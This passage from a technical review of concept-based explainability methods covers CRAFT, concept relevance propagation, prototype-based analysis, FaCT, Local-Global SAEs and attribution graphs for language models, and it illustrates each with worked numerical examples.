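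Near the output, however, simpler measures are enough. At the last hidden layer, the class score is a weighted sum of the activations. Fel and colleagues' paper on dictionary learning proved that four existing attribution methods rank the concepts there in the best possible order for this kind of removal test. The four methods include integrated gradients and occlusion, which zeroes one concept at a time. Sobol indices can get the order wrong, because they would rank a concept that contributes −8 above one that contributes +1.

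### Locating a concept in the image

*CRAFT* averages activations over positions, so a concept's coefficient doesn't show where the concept is in the image. To locate it, Fel and colleagues apply an ordinary attribution method to the coefficient as if it were a class score. This produces a concept attribution map, which shows the pixels that raise the coefficient for a concept such as stripes. One way to make the map is to cover parts of the image and recalculate the coefficient each time. Gradient-based methods instead need the derivative of the coefficient with respect to each pixel, which is harder to get because the coefficients u come from a non-negative least-squares fit rather than a simple formula.

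The pseudo-inverse of Wᵀ is easy to differentiate because it turns activations into coefficients in a single matrix multiplication, but it ignores the rule that no coefficient may be negative. With the earlier concepts, (2, 1, 0) for stripes and (0, 1, 3) for grass, suppose a photograph's activations are (4, 0, 0). The pseudo-inverse gives 1.63 for stripes and −0.16 for grass. The non-negative fit gives 1.6 for stripes and 0 for grass, and the grass coefficient stays at 0 if the activations change slightly. The correct gradient map for grass is therefore blank, while a map based on the pseudo-inverse would highlight pixels for a concept that the photograph does not contain.

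*CRAFT* differentiates the non-negative fit itself, using a technique called implicit differentiation. At the best fit, each concept meets one of two conditions. Either its coefficient is zero, or a tiny change in the coefficient would neither raise nor lower the squared error. Multiplying each coefficient by the slope of the error with respect to it must therefore give zero, and these products form a system of equations, F(u, a) = 0. If the activations change slightly, the coefficients have to change in a way that keeps F at zero, which gives

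∂u/∂a = −(∂F/∂u)⁻¹ ∂F/∂a

This requires only the final solution, not the steps the optimiser took to reach it. Multiplying the result by the derivative of the activations with respect to the pixels, which any neural-network software can compute, gives the derivative of the concepts with respect to the pixels.

For the class "chain saw", *CRAFT* found concepts that seem to correspond to the engine, the blade, a person's head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. The global explanation ranks these concepts by Sobol index, and the local explanation is a map that colours the regions of a single photograph where each one appears. A concept can be active without being important, so a user has to read the map together with an importance score.

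### Why a summary can be wrong about a single image

Explaining a class and a single image with the same concepts does not guarantee that the two explanations agree. For example, a class might have ten images and two concepts, A and B, whose contributions add up to the class score. A contributes 8 in the first image and nothing in the other nine, while B contributes 1 in all ten. A contributes more than B in the first image, but B contributes more on average across the class (1 versus 0.8).

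| Measure | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution in image 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution in each of the other nine | 0 | 1 |
| Mean contribution | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| TCAV score | 1 | 1 |
| Sobol index, averaged over images | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Sobol index, variances added up before dividing | 0.86 | 0.14 |

B has the higher mean contribution, so it is the more important concept for the class, although A supplies eight ninths of the first image's score. TCAV rates A and B equally because the score is linear, so its slope in each concept's direction is positive and the same for every image, even where A is absent.

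For the Sobol index, multiplying a contribution c by a random mask between 0 and 1 gives a variance of c²/12. In the first image, A's index is therefore 64/65, or 0.98, and B's is 0.02. In each of the other nine, A's is 0 and B's is 1. Averaging over the ten images gives A 0.10 and B 0.90, which puts B even further ahead. But adding up the variances over the ten images before dividing gives A 64/74 and B 10/74, which reverses the ranking. All these figures are correct, but the calculations weight a rare, strong effect against a common, weak one differently. A user who sees only a ranked list of concepts therefore needs to know which calculation produced it.

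The contributions in this example are exact, and Kůr and colleagues worked out when that holds for a real network. If the concepts rebuild the activations through a linear formula, as in *CRAFT*, and the rest of the network is also linear, then removing a concept, adding it on its own, and multiplying its coefficient by the gradient all give the same contribution. The contributions, together with a constant, then add up exactly to the network's score for the reconstructed activations, so they have the completeness that ICS lacks. This score differs from the real one by at most the reconstruction error times a constant that measures how quickly the score can change with the activations. If the remaining layers are not linear, there is a further error that depends on how sharply the output curves. These limits apply to the typical error over a set of images, not to each image, so the explanation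 of an unusual image could be off by much more than the limit.

Unusual images are often the ones that need explaining. *Visual-TCAV* notes that a global score may not reflect the model's reasons in an individual case, and that this matters most for mispredictions. If the first of the ten images were the only one the model got wrong, the summary would point the user to B, although the cause was A. Because both levels use the same concepts, the user can notice the discrepancy, but only by looking at that image or at the full spread of contributions instead of the mean.

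Explaining a mistake can also require comparing two classes. Stripes might add 5 to both the zebra score and the tiger score of a photograph, which makes them important for both classes but doesn't explain why the model chose one over the other. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) therefore scores the concepts in each image by their effect on the choice between two particular classes.

### Building global explanations from local ones

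Some methods avoid averaging over a whole class by grouping its local explanations first. In the ten-image example, no image has the mean contributions of 0.8 and 1.0, but each belongs to one of two groups, one with contributions of 8 and 1 and the other with 0 and 1.

An early version of this approach, *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), represents each local explanation as a list of weights, one per input feature. It groups similar lists and picks a real example from the centre of each group to represent it. It compares lists by both the order of the features and the size of their weights.

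Fel and colleagues did something similar with discovered concepts. They scored how important each concept was for each image in a class, then placed images with similar scores close together on a two-dimensional map. They coloured each image by its most important concept. Two photographs of lemons that look quite different can still be close together on this map if the classifier relied on the same concept for both.

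The map led to two summary figures for each concept. Prevalence is how often the concept is the most important one in an image, and reliability is how often the model is right in those cases. For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of images. A pile of round yellow objects was a much less reliable sign, and the model was right only 40% of the time when it relied mainly on this concept. The map also helped to explain errors. The classifier had labelled an orange as a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof as a lemon because it was shaped like a lemon wedge. In the ten-image example, A would have a prevalence of 10% and B 90%, which still ranks B first but shows that A sometimes dominates. However, prevalence counts only the top concept in each image, so it misses strategies that depend on a combination of concepts.

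Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, kept the whole list of concept scores for each image. They treated each channel in a layer as a concept, so there was no dictionary to learn and no reconstruction error. For each class, they fitted a Gaussian mixture model to these scores, which describes the data as several overlapping clouds of points. The centre of each cloud is a prototype, a typical combination of concepts that leads the model to that class. For instance, close-up and distant photographs of flamingos might have separate prototypes.

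The prototypes revealed problems in ImageNet that an average would probably have hidden. The class "tiger cat" had a prototype of tigers, and "passenger car", which refers to a railway carriage, had one of buses. Other prototypes showed cats in boxes, dogs with tennis balls, and white wolves behind fences, which pointed to shortcuts. A concept for blur was important for recognising milk cans because many of the training images had low resolution.

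The prototypes also help explain a single image. Subtracting the nearest prototype from a new image's concept scores shows which concepts the model used more or less than usual. In one example, the model labelled a bird as a flamingo while relying on the colour red much less than it usually does for flamingos. If an image is far from every prototype, the user receives a warning that the prediction is unusual. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) applies the same procedure to models that outline or locate objects in images of disasters, and labels each new prediction as ordinary or an outlier.

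In *Towards Linking Local and Global Explanations for AI Assessments*, Haedecke, Akila and von Rueden (2024) proposed concept explanation clusters, which group cases by both their input data and their local explanations. In *Global Properties from Local Explanations with Concept Explanation Clusters*, Haedecke, Akila and von Rüden (2026) reported that the method found both common and rare decision patterns in tables and text. Its concepts are combinations of input features that people can understand, such as particular words or table columns, rather than directions in a network's activations, so it links local and global explanations without describing what happens inside the model.

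Grouping preserves differences that averaging removes, but the result depends on how many groups the user chooses. A group of one is easy to spot among ten images, but in a class with a thousand, a single image dominated by concept A would probably be absorbed into a larger group, and only an outlier check, like the one Dreyer and colleagues use, would find it. Errors in the local explanations also carry over to the groups. If the concept scores for each image are unfaithful to the model, images may cluster neatly into strategies that the model does not use.

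## How can relevance be traced through a single concept inside the network?

To explain a photograph, *CRAFT* calculates a Sobol index for how much stripes matter to the class score and separately maps the pixels that raise the coefficient for stripes. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues introduced in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), does both in one procedure. It starts at the class score and works backwards through a chosen concept to the pixels, so the map shows only the evidence that reached the class score through that concept. The concepts are usually the network's own channels, so CRP needs no concept dictionary.

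### Layer-wise Relevance Propagation

CRP extends an older way of making attribution maps, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP). LRP treats the class score as a quantity of "relevance" and shares it out backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. If unit i has activation aᵢ and a connection of weight wᵢⱼ to unit j, it contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ, and unit j adds up all such contributions to get zⱼ. Unit j then passes this much relevance to unit i:

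Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ ÷ zⱼ) × Rⱼ

A unit's relevance is the total it receives from the layer above. Suppose two channels feed the zebra score. A stripes channel has an activation of 2 and a weight of 3, so it contributes 6. A channel for the outline of a horse has an activation of 1 and a weight of 4, so it contributes 4. The score is 10, so the stripes channel receives a relevance of 6 and the outline channel receives 4. The total relevance stays at 10 in every layer down to the pixels, which is called conservation. In real networks, conservation holds only approximately because many units also add a constant, which takes a share of the relevance.

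Contributions can be negative. For example, suppose a unit subtracts one input from another and replaces a negative result with zero. With inputs of 2 and 1, it outputs 1. If its relevance is also 1, the inputs receive relevances of 2 and −1. These sum to 1, but setting the first input to zero would lower the output by only 1. Relevance therefore divides up a score, and a channel's share can differ from the effect of removing that channel.

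How relevance is divided also depends on the rule, so the same channel would get a different relevance under another combination of rules. Because the basic rule tends to give noisy maps in deep networks, Achtibat and colleagues combined three variants. They used almost the basic rule near the output, counted only positive contributions in most of the earlier layers, and in the first layer spread relevance equally over all connected inputs, whatever their weights.

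### Keeping only one channel

An ordinary LRP map adds together the relevance that arrives at each pixel through every channel. CRP separates these flows by setting the relevance of all but the chosen channels to zero on the way back:

Rᵢ←ⱼ(x | θ ∪ θₗ) = (zᵢⱼ ÷ zⱼ) × [Σ δ(j, c)] × Rⱼ(x | θ), summing over the channels c in θₗ

Here x is the image, θ holds the conditions already set higher up, such as the class "zebra", and θₗ lists the channels to keep in layer l. The term δ(j, c) is 1 if unit j belongs to channel c and 0 otherwise, so the bracket keeps the relevance of units in the listed channels and removes the rest. Layers without a condition let all the relevance through.

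In the zebra example, suppose the animal's flank accounts for two thirds of the stripes channel's relevance and a quarter of the outline channel's, and the legs account for the rest in each case.

| Part of the image | Through stripes | Through outline | Ordinary map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flank | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Legs | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Keeping only the stripes channel gives a map whose relevance values sum to 6. In the ordinary map, the flank and the legs look equally important, and a user could not tell that they matter for different reasons.

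An ordinary map can also mislead readers about which concept matters most. In one photograph of a dog, Achtibat and colleagues found that fur contributed more to the class "dog" than the eye did. The eye still stood out in the ordinary map because its relevance, though smaller in total, was concentrated in far fewer pixels, so each was coloured more strongly. Summing the relevance in each channel's map corrects this by showing each concept's total contribution.

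For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary map highlighted the head, especially a black eye and a red stripe. It did not show whether the colour or the shape of these features mattered. CRP traced the largest contribution to a dotted texture on the bird's torso, and found separate channels for red spots and black eyes at the head. Achtibat and colleagues also made what they call a concept atlas, which colours each region of the photograph by its most relevant channels. It showed that the red-spot channel also responded to a red streak in the tail.

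Users can set conditions in several layers at once. Selecting two channels in the same layer keeps relevance that passes through either one, while selecting a channel in each of two layers keeps only relevance that passes through both. Users can break a concept into simpler ones this way. In a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, a channel that seemed to stand for "animal on branch" drew much of its relevance from lower-layer channels for horizontal wood, knobbly brown surfaces and colourful feathers. This breakdown applies only to that photograph, since the same channel could respond to other combinations in other images.

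These multi-layer results need more caution in large networks. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, describe the relevance of a set of units as the sum over all paths through them. They compared the relevance passing through pairs of units in different layers with an interaction effect, measured by removing the units separately and together. The correlation was 0.95 in a small network that classifies handwritten digits, but only 0.53 for pairs of channels in VGG-16, a widely used image classifier.

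The number of channels is also a practical problem. Using a related form of relevance propagation, *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) found that half the evidence in a late layer passed through 24 of its 512 channels, and half the evidence in an earlier layer passed through 65 channels. A user who looks at only the top five maps may therefore miss much of the evidence, while a user who looks at all 24 has many maps to read. In Achtibat and colleagues' user study, people given CRP explanations were the best at detecting a model's reliance on a black border but rated the explanations the least clear.

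### Choosing reference examples by relevance

A CRP map shows where a channel's evidence lies, but the user still needs reference examples to work out what the channel detects. The usual way to find them is activation maximisation, which picks the images that activate the channel most strongly. Achtibat and colleagues proposed Relevance Maximization (RelMax), which picks the images in which the channel mattered most to the output. For each image x, the two methods calculate

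activation score = Σ zᵢ(x)

relevance score = Σ Rᵢ(x | θ)

where the sums run over all positions in the channel. Both methods then rank the images and show those at the top. Taking the largest value in the channel instead of the sum gives another version of each.

The subtracting unit from earlier shows how the rankings can differ. With inputs of 2 and 1, it outputs 1, and both inputs get some relevance. In another image, the inputs might be 5 and 6. Both are much more active, but their difference is negative, so the unit outputs zero and passes no relevance to either. Activation maximisation would still select the second image to represent these inputs.

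A channel in VGG-16 behaved similarly. Eight of the ten classes that activated it most strongly on average were vehicles, such as ambulances and fire engines, and the other two were bananas and artichokes. Its relevance, however, was highest for alligators, limousines and crocodiles. In the photograph that activated it most, which showed an ambulance, the channel ranked only 27th in its layer by relevance and accounted for 0.8% of the total absolute relevance. In the top alligator photograph, it ranked second and accounted for 5.1%. The network seemed to use the channel for grey, scaly textures, which people would probably not guess from the brightly coloured vehicles alone.

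RelMax was also less sensitive to how the score is calculated. For a channel used mostly for sea scenes, both versions of RelMax and the summed version of activation maximisation selected maritime images. Activation maximisation using the largest single activation mostly selected images of long-haired dogs' legs.

Even good example images can mislead people when shown whole. In one set, Achtibat and colleagues admit that a red dot on a bird's head and a blue spark on a drill distracted them. They cropped each image to the area that could have affected the channel and blacked out the parts with low relevance. This left the streaks on the bird's breast and the hair-like sparks beside the drill.

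RelMax also has biases. It tends to rank images higher when the model classifies them confidently, because LRP starts from the class score, so it may miss unusual uses of a channel. Errors in the relevance rule also affect which examples people see. Achtibat and colleagues suggest looking at both the most strongly activating and the most relevant examples, because the first show what a channel can respond to and the second show what the network uses it for.

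RelMax can also choose examples for one class at a time. For example, a channel for red was most relevant on average for strawberries, ambulances and hens, and separate sets of examples showed berries, stripes on vehicles and other red features. CRP thus links global and local explanations, because a user can rank the classes that rely on a channel, see how each one uses it, and then find the same channel in a single photograph.

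### The watermark and button filters

Achtibat and colleagues used this link to investigate a photograph of a safe that VGG-16 had classified correctly. The ordinary map highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, which contained a faint watermark. They looked for the filters (sets of weights that each produce one channel) that were most relevant in that band. The images that most strongly activated these filters suggested thin white strokes but not watermarks. The RelMax examples mostly showed white lettering.

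They then switched off the 20 most relevant filters one after another. The filters had helped the prediction, but the network could recognise this safe without them. That result comes from a single photograph, and the network might rely more heavily on lettering to recognise other safes.

Achtibat and colleagues also searched for every class in which one of these filters, number 361, had high relevance. The training images for whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers contained similar watermarks. The network had learned one shortcut and applied it to several classes. But the same filter also detected a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, which are legitimate evidence. Deleting the filter would remove the shortcut but could also make the network worse at recognizing pumas, so they suggest correcting only the affected classes.

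Four other filters in VGG-16 appeared to duplicate each other. All responded to buttons or keys, and their activation maps were partly similar on photographs of both laptops and remote controls. Their relevance was very different:

| Filter | What it seems to detect | For "laptop" | For "remote control" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | Round buttons | Counts against | Counts for |
| 357 | Keyboard layout | Counts for | Counts against |
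| 446 | Both round and angular buttons | Little or no effect | Little or no effect |

Filter 446 was highly relevant for typewriter keyboards instead. Merging the four filters into a single "buttons" concept because they activate together would combine evidence for a laptop with evidence against it. A Sobol index has no sign, so it would not separate the two kinds of evidence either.

### When one channel is not one concept

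So far, each channel has counted as one concept. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) does the same for a network that processes DNA sequences rather than images. It treats each filter as a concept and uses CRP to map which bases, through that filter, support a prediction for a given cell type.

Achtibat and colleagues accept that the assumption is a simplification. Several channels can share a concept, as the two "dots" channels on the northern flicker seem to do. A channel can also be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things, like the one that responded to both vehicles and coarse textures. CRP can still locate such a channel's evidence correctly, but the user can't give the channel a single name, and a few reference examples may show only one of its meanings.

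One response is to look for directions that combine several channels. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) used activations to separate polysemantic neurons into such directions in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*. CRP could in principle follow a direction instead of a channel, but the concepts might then no longer reconstruct the activations exactly.

Another response is to keep the channel but separate the different concepts it responds to. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) suspected that a polysemantic neuron gets its different meanings from different groups of neurons in the layer below. They took the 100 images that activated a neuron most strongly and calculated how much each lower neuron contributed in each image. They then clustered these contributions with k-means and treated each cluster as a separate "virtual" neuron. One neuron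 split into hairy dogs and mazes, and another into lipstick and wild boar. They assign a new image to the cluster closest to its own contributions.

Clustering the contributions to a neuron worked better than clustering activations, which respond to everything in the picture. For a neuron that detected vegetation on the horizon, two images could have very different activations just because one contained a boat and the other an aeroplane. The contributions to that neuron depended much less on such objects. However, *PURE* evaluated the groups by using CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to measure the similarity of their image crops, and did not test them with people. The user also has to choose the number of groups, so a neuron with one meaning can be split in two.

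### Explaining one object in a scene

*Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) applies CRP to models that find several objects in a picture, where an explanation has to concern one of them. For an object detector, CRP starts from the class score of one chosen bounding box, the rectangle that the detector draws around an object, and sets all other outputs to zero. For a segmentation model, which labels every pixel, it starts from all the pixels that the model assigned to the chosen class. The rest of the procedure is unchanged.

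Ordinary maps add little here because they often resemble the outline the model has already drawn. Activations don't help much either, since the most active channel may belong to another object. In a photograph of a horse jumping a hurdle, some of the strongest activations could come from the rider. CRP found a "vertical bar" concept that contributed to the model's output for the horse, and the concept's map lay on the hurdle. A user can search a whole dataset for concepts that depend on the background by comparing each concept's map with the known outline of the object.

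### Typical and atypical predictions

A user cannot tell from a list of relevant channels whether the model normally works that way. The prototypes in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* let the user compare a prediction with the model's usual behavior. Dreyer and colleagues used LRP to calculate the concept scores behind these prototypes. For the flamingo that lacked red, the comparison also showed that the model had relied unusually heavily on water.

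Relevance was better than activation for spotting unusual images. Dreyer and colleagues tested whether the prototypes could pick out images from other, similar classes, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Prototypes based on relevance scored between 71 and 83 on three networks, while those based on average activations scored between 56 and 61. However, activations produced more stable prototypes on two of the three networks.

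The method can also flag images unlike anything in the training data. For networks trained to identify birds, it averaged 98 on the same scale, compared with 92 for the best of three existing detectors. On two broader datasets, one of those detectors did slightly better. The advantage of the prototypes is that a user can find out why a detection failed. One blurred photograph of an unrelated scene passed as a typical "Windsor tie" because the network had learned to treat blur as evidence for the class, as with milk cans.

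A prediction can be typical of its class and still be wrong, because many predictions can share the same flaw. The most relevant concept in the main prototype for "carton" was a grey watermark in Chinese, so a carton classified by its watermark would count as typical. The network also used cats as evidence for cartons. Photographs of cats in cartons first appeared as a cluster of outliers, but they received their own prototype when Dreyer and colleagues allowed more prototypes. Somebody therefore has to inspect each prototype before using it to approve new predictions. Classes with few images are harder to handle because the estimates of how concepts vary together become unstable.

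## Can the link between levels be trained, and does it extend to language models?

CRAFT and CRP explain networks that are already trained, so the contributions they assign to concepts are either estimated or dependent on a choice of rule. Two designs for image classifiers instead make the link between concepts and outputs part of the model. FaCT sends every prediction through its concepts, and Local-Global SAEs learn how concepts in small patches combine into concepts for the whole image. For language models, researchers have trained a more readable substitute for part of the network and traced individual outputs through it.

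### A classifier that computes with its concepts

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built FaCT from B-cos layers. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds a constant, and that constant takes a share of the output that belongs to no input. A B-cos unit has no constant. For inputs x and weights w of length one, it outputs

output = |cos(w, x)|^(B−1) × (w · x)

Here cos is the cosine similarity between the inputs and the weights, and B controls how much the unit's output shrinks when the two don't line up. With weights (0.6, 0.8), inputs (4, 3) and B = 2, the weighted sum is 4.8 and the cosine is 0.96. The unit outputs about 4.6, and each input contributes about 2.3.

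For any one image the cosine is just a number, so each layer amounts to a table of multipliers applied to its inputs. Multiplying the tables of successive layers gives a single table that leads from any layer to the class score, with nothing left over. FaCT places an SAE, also without constants, between two of the layers and passes only the SAE's reconstruction to the layers above. The class score is then

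score = Σₖ Σₚ Wₚₖ Uₚₖ

where Uₚₖ is the activation of concept k at position p, and Wₚₖ is its multiplier for this image. Adding up the terms for one concept gives its contribution. The same arithmetic in the earlier layers divides a concept's activation among the pixels. With SAEs at two depths, it also divides a later concept among earlier ones. In the school bus example, a "curve" concept supplied 2.9% of the activation of a "wheel" concept.

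*CRAFT*'s concepts leave part of the activations unexplained, which the network still uses. FaCT discards that part, so its predictions cannot depend on anything outside the concepts. This lowered accuracy by less than 3% on ImageNet and less than 1% on a dataset of bird species, compared with the B-cos networks that the FaCT models started from. The SAE added less than 0.2 milliseconds per image. The guarantee applies only to FaCT, so someone who wants to understand an ordinary classifier would have to replace it with a FaCT model.

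As in LRP, a concept's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. Here, this happens because removing one concept changes the multipliers of the others. In the example above, the second input contributes 2.3, but setting it to zero lowers the output by 3.2, from 4.6 to 1.4.

The contributions still ranked concepts well. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of importance, using eight images from each of 50 ImageNet classes. The class score fell faster when they ranked concepts by contribution than by gradients or Sobol indices. The comparison put Sobol indices at a disadvantage because they need many runs per concept. With thousands of concepts, even an eighth of *CRAFT*'s sampling took more than 32,000 runs per image.

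The deletion test also revealed a few early-layer concepts that were active in every image, and removing them made accuracy collapse suddenly. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these concepts represent the average activation. If so, a large contribution from one of them is correct but does little to explain to a user why the model classified a particular image as a zebra. Ranking concepts by contribution still outperformed the alternatives when these concepts were left in place.

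FaCT does not solve the problem of unstable dictionaries either. SAEs trained with different numbers of active concepts had an average similarity of 0.70 to 0.76, so the contributions are exact for one of several possible sets of concepts.

Mistakes are easier to examine when classes share a set of concepts. FaCT labelled a photograph of a basketball game "volleyball", and an ordinary attribution map did not clearly show why. FaCT's concepts for the ball, the jerseys, a person in a sports shirt and bare limbs contributed to both the volleyball and basketball scores, while one other concept contributed only to volleyball and another only to basketball. CRAFT produced a separate list of concepts for each class, and both lists included what looked like the same floor, without linking them.

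### Training a bridge from patches to the whole image

A vision transformer, a common type of image model, divides an image into a grid of patches and keeps one list of activations for each patch and another for the whole image. An SAE trained on the patches might find stripes and hooves, and one trained on the whole-image activations might find "zebra", but neither would show how stripes and hooves relate to "zebra". Benou and Riklin Raviv connected two such SAEs in their Local-Global SAE (LG-SAE). In their main experiments with CLIP, the patch SAE had 8,192 concepts and the whole-image SAE had 2,048.

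The connection is a table C, called the bridge, with one row per image concept and one column per patch concept. It predicts the image concepts from the patch concepts:

ẑ_G = ReLU(C z̄_L + b)

Here z̄_L lists the patch-concept activations averaged over all patches, b is a list of constants, and ẑ_G is the prediction of the image-concept activations z_G. The entries of C cannot be negative, and a penalty pushes most of them to zero. In the trained CLIP model, 99.5% of the entries were zero, so each image concept depends on a short list of patch concepts.

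Benou and Riklin Raviv train in three stages, because training everything at once would fit the bridge to features that were still changing. They first train the two SAEs separately. They then freeze both and fit the bridge so that ẑ_G is close to z_G and can also be used to rebuild the original whole-image activations. In the last stage, they alternate between adjusting the patch SAE, with an extra penalty for poor predictions of z_G, and refitting the bridge.

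To classify images, they train a linear layer with weights W on the image concepts. Two formulas then explain a prediction of class c:

contribution of image concept i to the class = W[c, i] × z_G[i]

relevance of patch concept j to image concept i = C[i, j] × z̄_L[j]

Suppose the image concept "zebra" has an activation of 1.5 and a weight of 4, so it adds 6 to the class score. Stripes have an average activation of 0.5 and a bridge entry of 2, and manes have an average activation of 0.2 and a bridge entry of 1. If b is zero, stripes account for 1.0 of the zebra concept's activation and manes for 0.2, which leaves 0.3 unexplained.

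That gap matters because the classifier uses the real z_G, not the bridge's prediction of it. The first formula describes what the classifier computes, while the second is a fitted approximation that captured about 80% of the variation in z_G. An LG-SAE explanation is therefore exact from the image concepts to the class, but only approximate from the patches to the image concepts.

Benou and Riklin Raviv tested the bridge on photographs in which people had outlined 40 parts from 11 kinds of object, such as the wings and feet of birds. They picked the image concept that best tracked each kind of object and the patch concept that best matched each part, then checked which pairs the bridge connected. The F1 score combines the share of the bridge's links that were correct with the share of the true links it found.

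| Model and type of SAE | LG-SAE | Co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, BatchTopK | 0.893 | 0.714 |
| CLIP, TopK | 0.751 | 0.697 |
| DINOv2, BatchTopK | 0.741 | 0.526 |

The co-occurrence method links concepts that tend to be active in the same images. The advantage of training was much smaller with ordinary TopK SAEs than with BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active concepts over a batch, so the number can vary between inputs. On DINOv2, the bridge found twice as many true links as co-occurrence, but more of its links were wrong. The test also measures agreement with human knowledge about objects. A bridge that links birds to wings has learned something true about birds, but CLIP might recognise birds mainly by other means.

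The LG-SAE classifier was slightly less accurate than a linear classifier that uses CLIP's activations directly. On ImageNet it was right 78.4% of the time, compared with 80.2% for the linear classifier. On a dataset of scenes the figures were 54.5% and 55.1%.

Benou and Riklin Raviv set one patch concept to zero inside the outline of the matching part, passed the change through the bridge and recalculated the class probabilities. Suppressing "snake body", one of the three parts with the largest effects, lowered the probability of the predicted class by 16.7 percentage points on average, and by more than 30 in the most affected image. Suppressing the same concepts outside the outline had much less effect, and suppressing random concepts had almost none. The result shows that a user can steer the classifier by editing patches. It does not show that CLIP builds its image concepts from those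 patches, because the change passed only through the bridge and not through CLIP's own layers. Altering the patch activations inside CLIP and running its last layer again would test whether it does.

Links between concepts don't have to be trained. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) learns a single dictionary of patch concepts and works out the links afterwards. One concept becomes the parent of another if it is active in nearly every patch where the other is active. "Turtle", for example, would be the parent of both "leatherback turtle" and "turtle shell". Comparing patches instead of whole images stops "field" from becoming the parent of "cow". In Benou and Riklin Raviv's comparison, *CFM* was slightly more accurate than their own model on both datasets (78.9% and 55.4%). But all its concepts belong to patches, so its links do not explain how a model builds its representation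 of the whole image.

### Two meanings of "global"

The whole-image sense of "global" in LG-SAE cuts across the distinction between global and local explanations:

| Link | The same for every image | For one image |
|---|---|---|
| From patch concept to image concept | C[i, j] | C[i, j] × z̄_L[j] |
| From image concept to class | W[c, i] | W[c, i] × z_G[i] |

The last column gives only local explanations, even when the concept describes the whole picture. The middle column can be used to build a global explanation, but it isn't a complete one. A "zoo enclosure" concept might have a large weight for zebras but be active in only two zebra photographs out of a thousand. To summarise the class, a user still has to average the contributions over its images, with the difficulties that averaging brings.

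### Attribution graphs for language models

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its attention layers move information between positions in the text, and its multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to draw the steps behind one predicted token as a graph, using features that keep the same meaning across prompts.

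The features come from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE. An SAE reconstructs the activations it receives, while a transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output, so its features can replace the MLP's calculation. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. Replacing all the MLPs with these features gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer language model, the largest replacement model had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy prompts, where the original predicted the next token with more than 80% confidence.

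Because a 50% match is too poor to explain a particular output, they build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model and record how far the transcoder's output is from each MLP's real output. They then add these errors back in. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, along with the factors that rescale the activations. On that prompt, the outputs now match the original's exactly, and the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

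edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its total input, before the threshold that decides whether it becomes active. Besides features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the errors and the possible outputs. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour, but hundreds of nodes often remain.

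Researchers interpret a node by reading passages from a large body of text in which its feature is active. The resulting description is global because it covers many contexts, while the edges are local. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, showed three main routes. Two estimated the size of the answer, one more precisely than the other. The third used a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to work out that the answer ends in 5. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the final 6 in the original model, it answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. But when they suppressed the feature for the final 9, it answered 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 in the last digit would have given 92.

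The addition example also shows how a poor global description can spoil a local explanation. Ameisen and colleagues had concluded from text passages alone that the "6 plus 9" feature represented sums ending in 5. They noticed the mistake only because they could check the feature against every two-digit sum. Such an exhaustive check is impossible for most concepts.

It is less clear how much the transcoder adds to the model's own neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that many transcoder features are essentially single neurons, but it also reports what it calls weak evidence of an exception. When the model Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three relevant neurons responded, one to "red" and "transparent", another to colour words in general, and a third to words that sound like "ted". The transcoder had features for "red" alone, and their weights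 were close to a combination of the weights of a few neurons.

Other researchers have reproduced the method on several small open models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends it to a model that takes both images and text, but human experts work out the final circuit from each graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to models that generate images. Each graph explains a single feature at one position and one step of the generation process, so it covers only a small part of how the model produces an image.

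### What the graphs leave out

The error nodes make the outputs match, but they have no inputs and no meaning, so a trace that reaches one stops there. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled-spelling request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not find what had triggered the refusal. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, with researchers from five organisations, report that error nodes often block the important parts of a graph.

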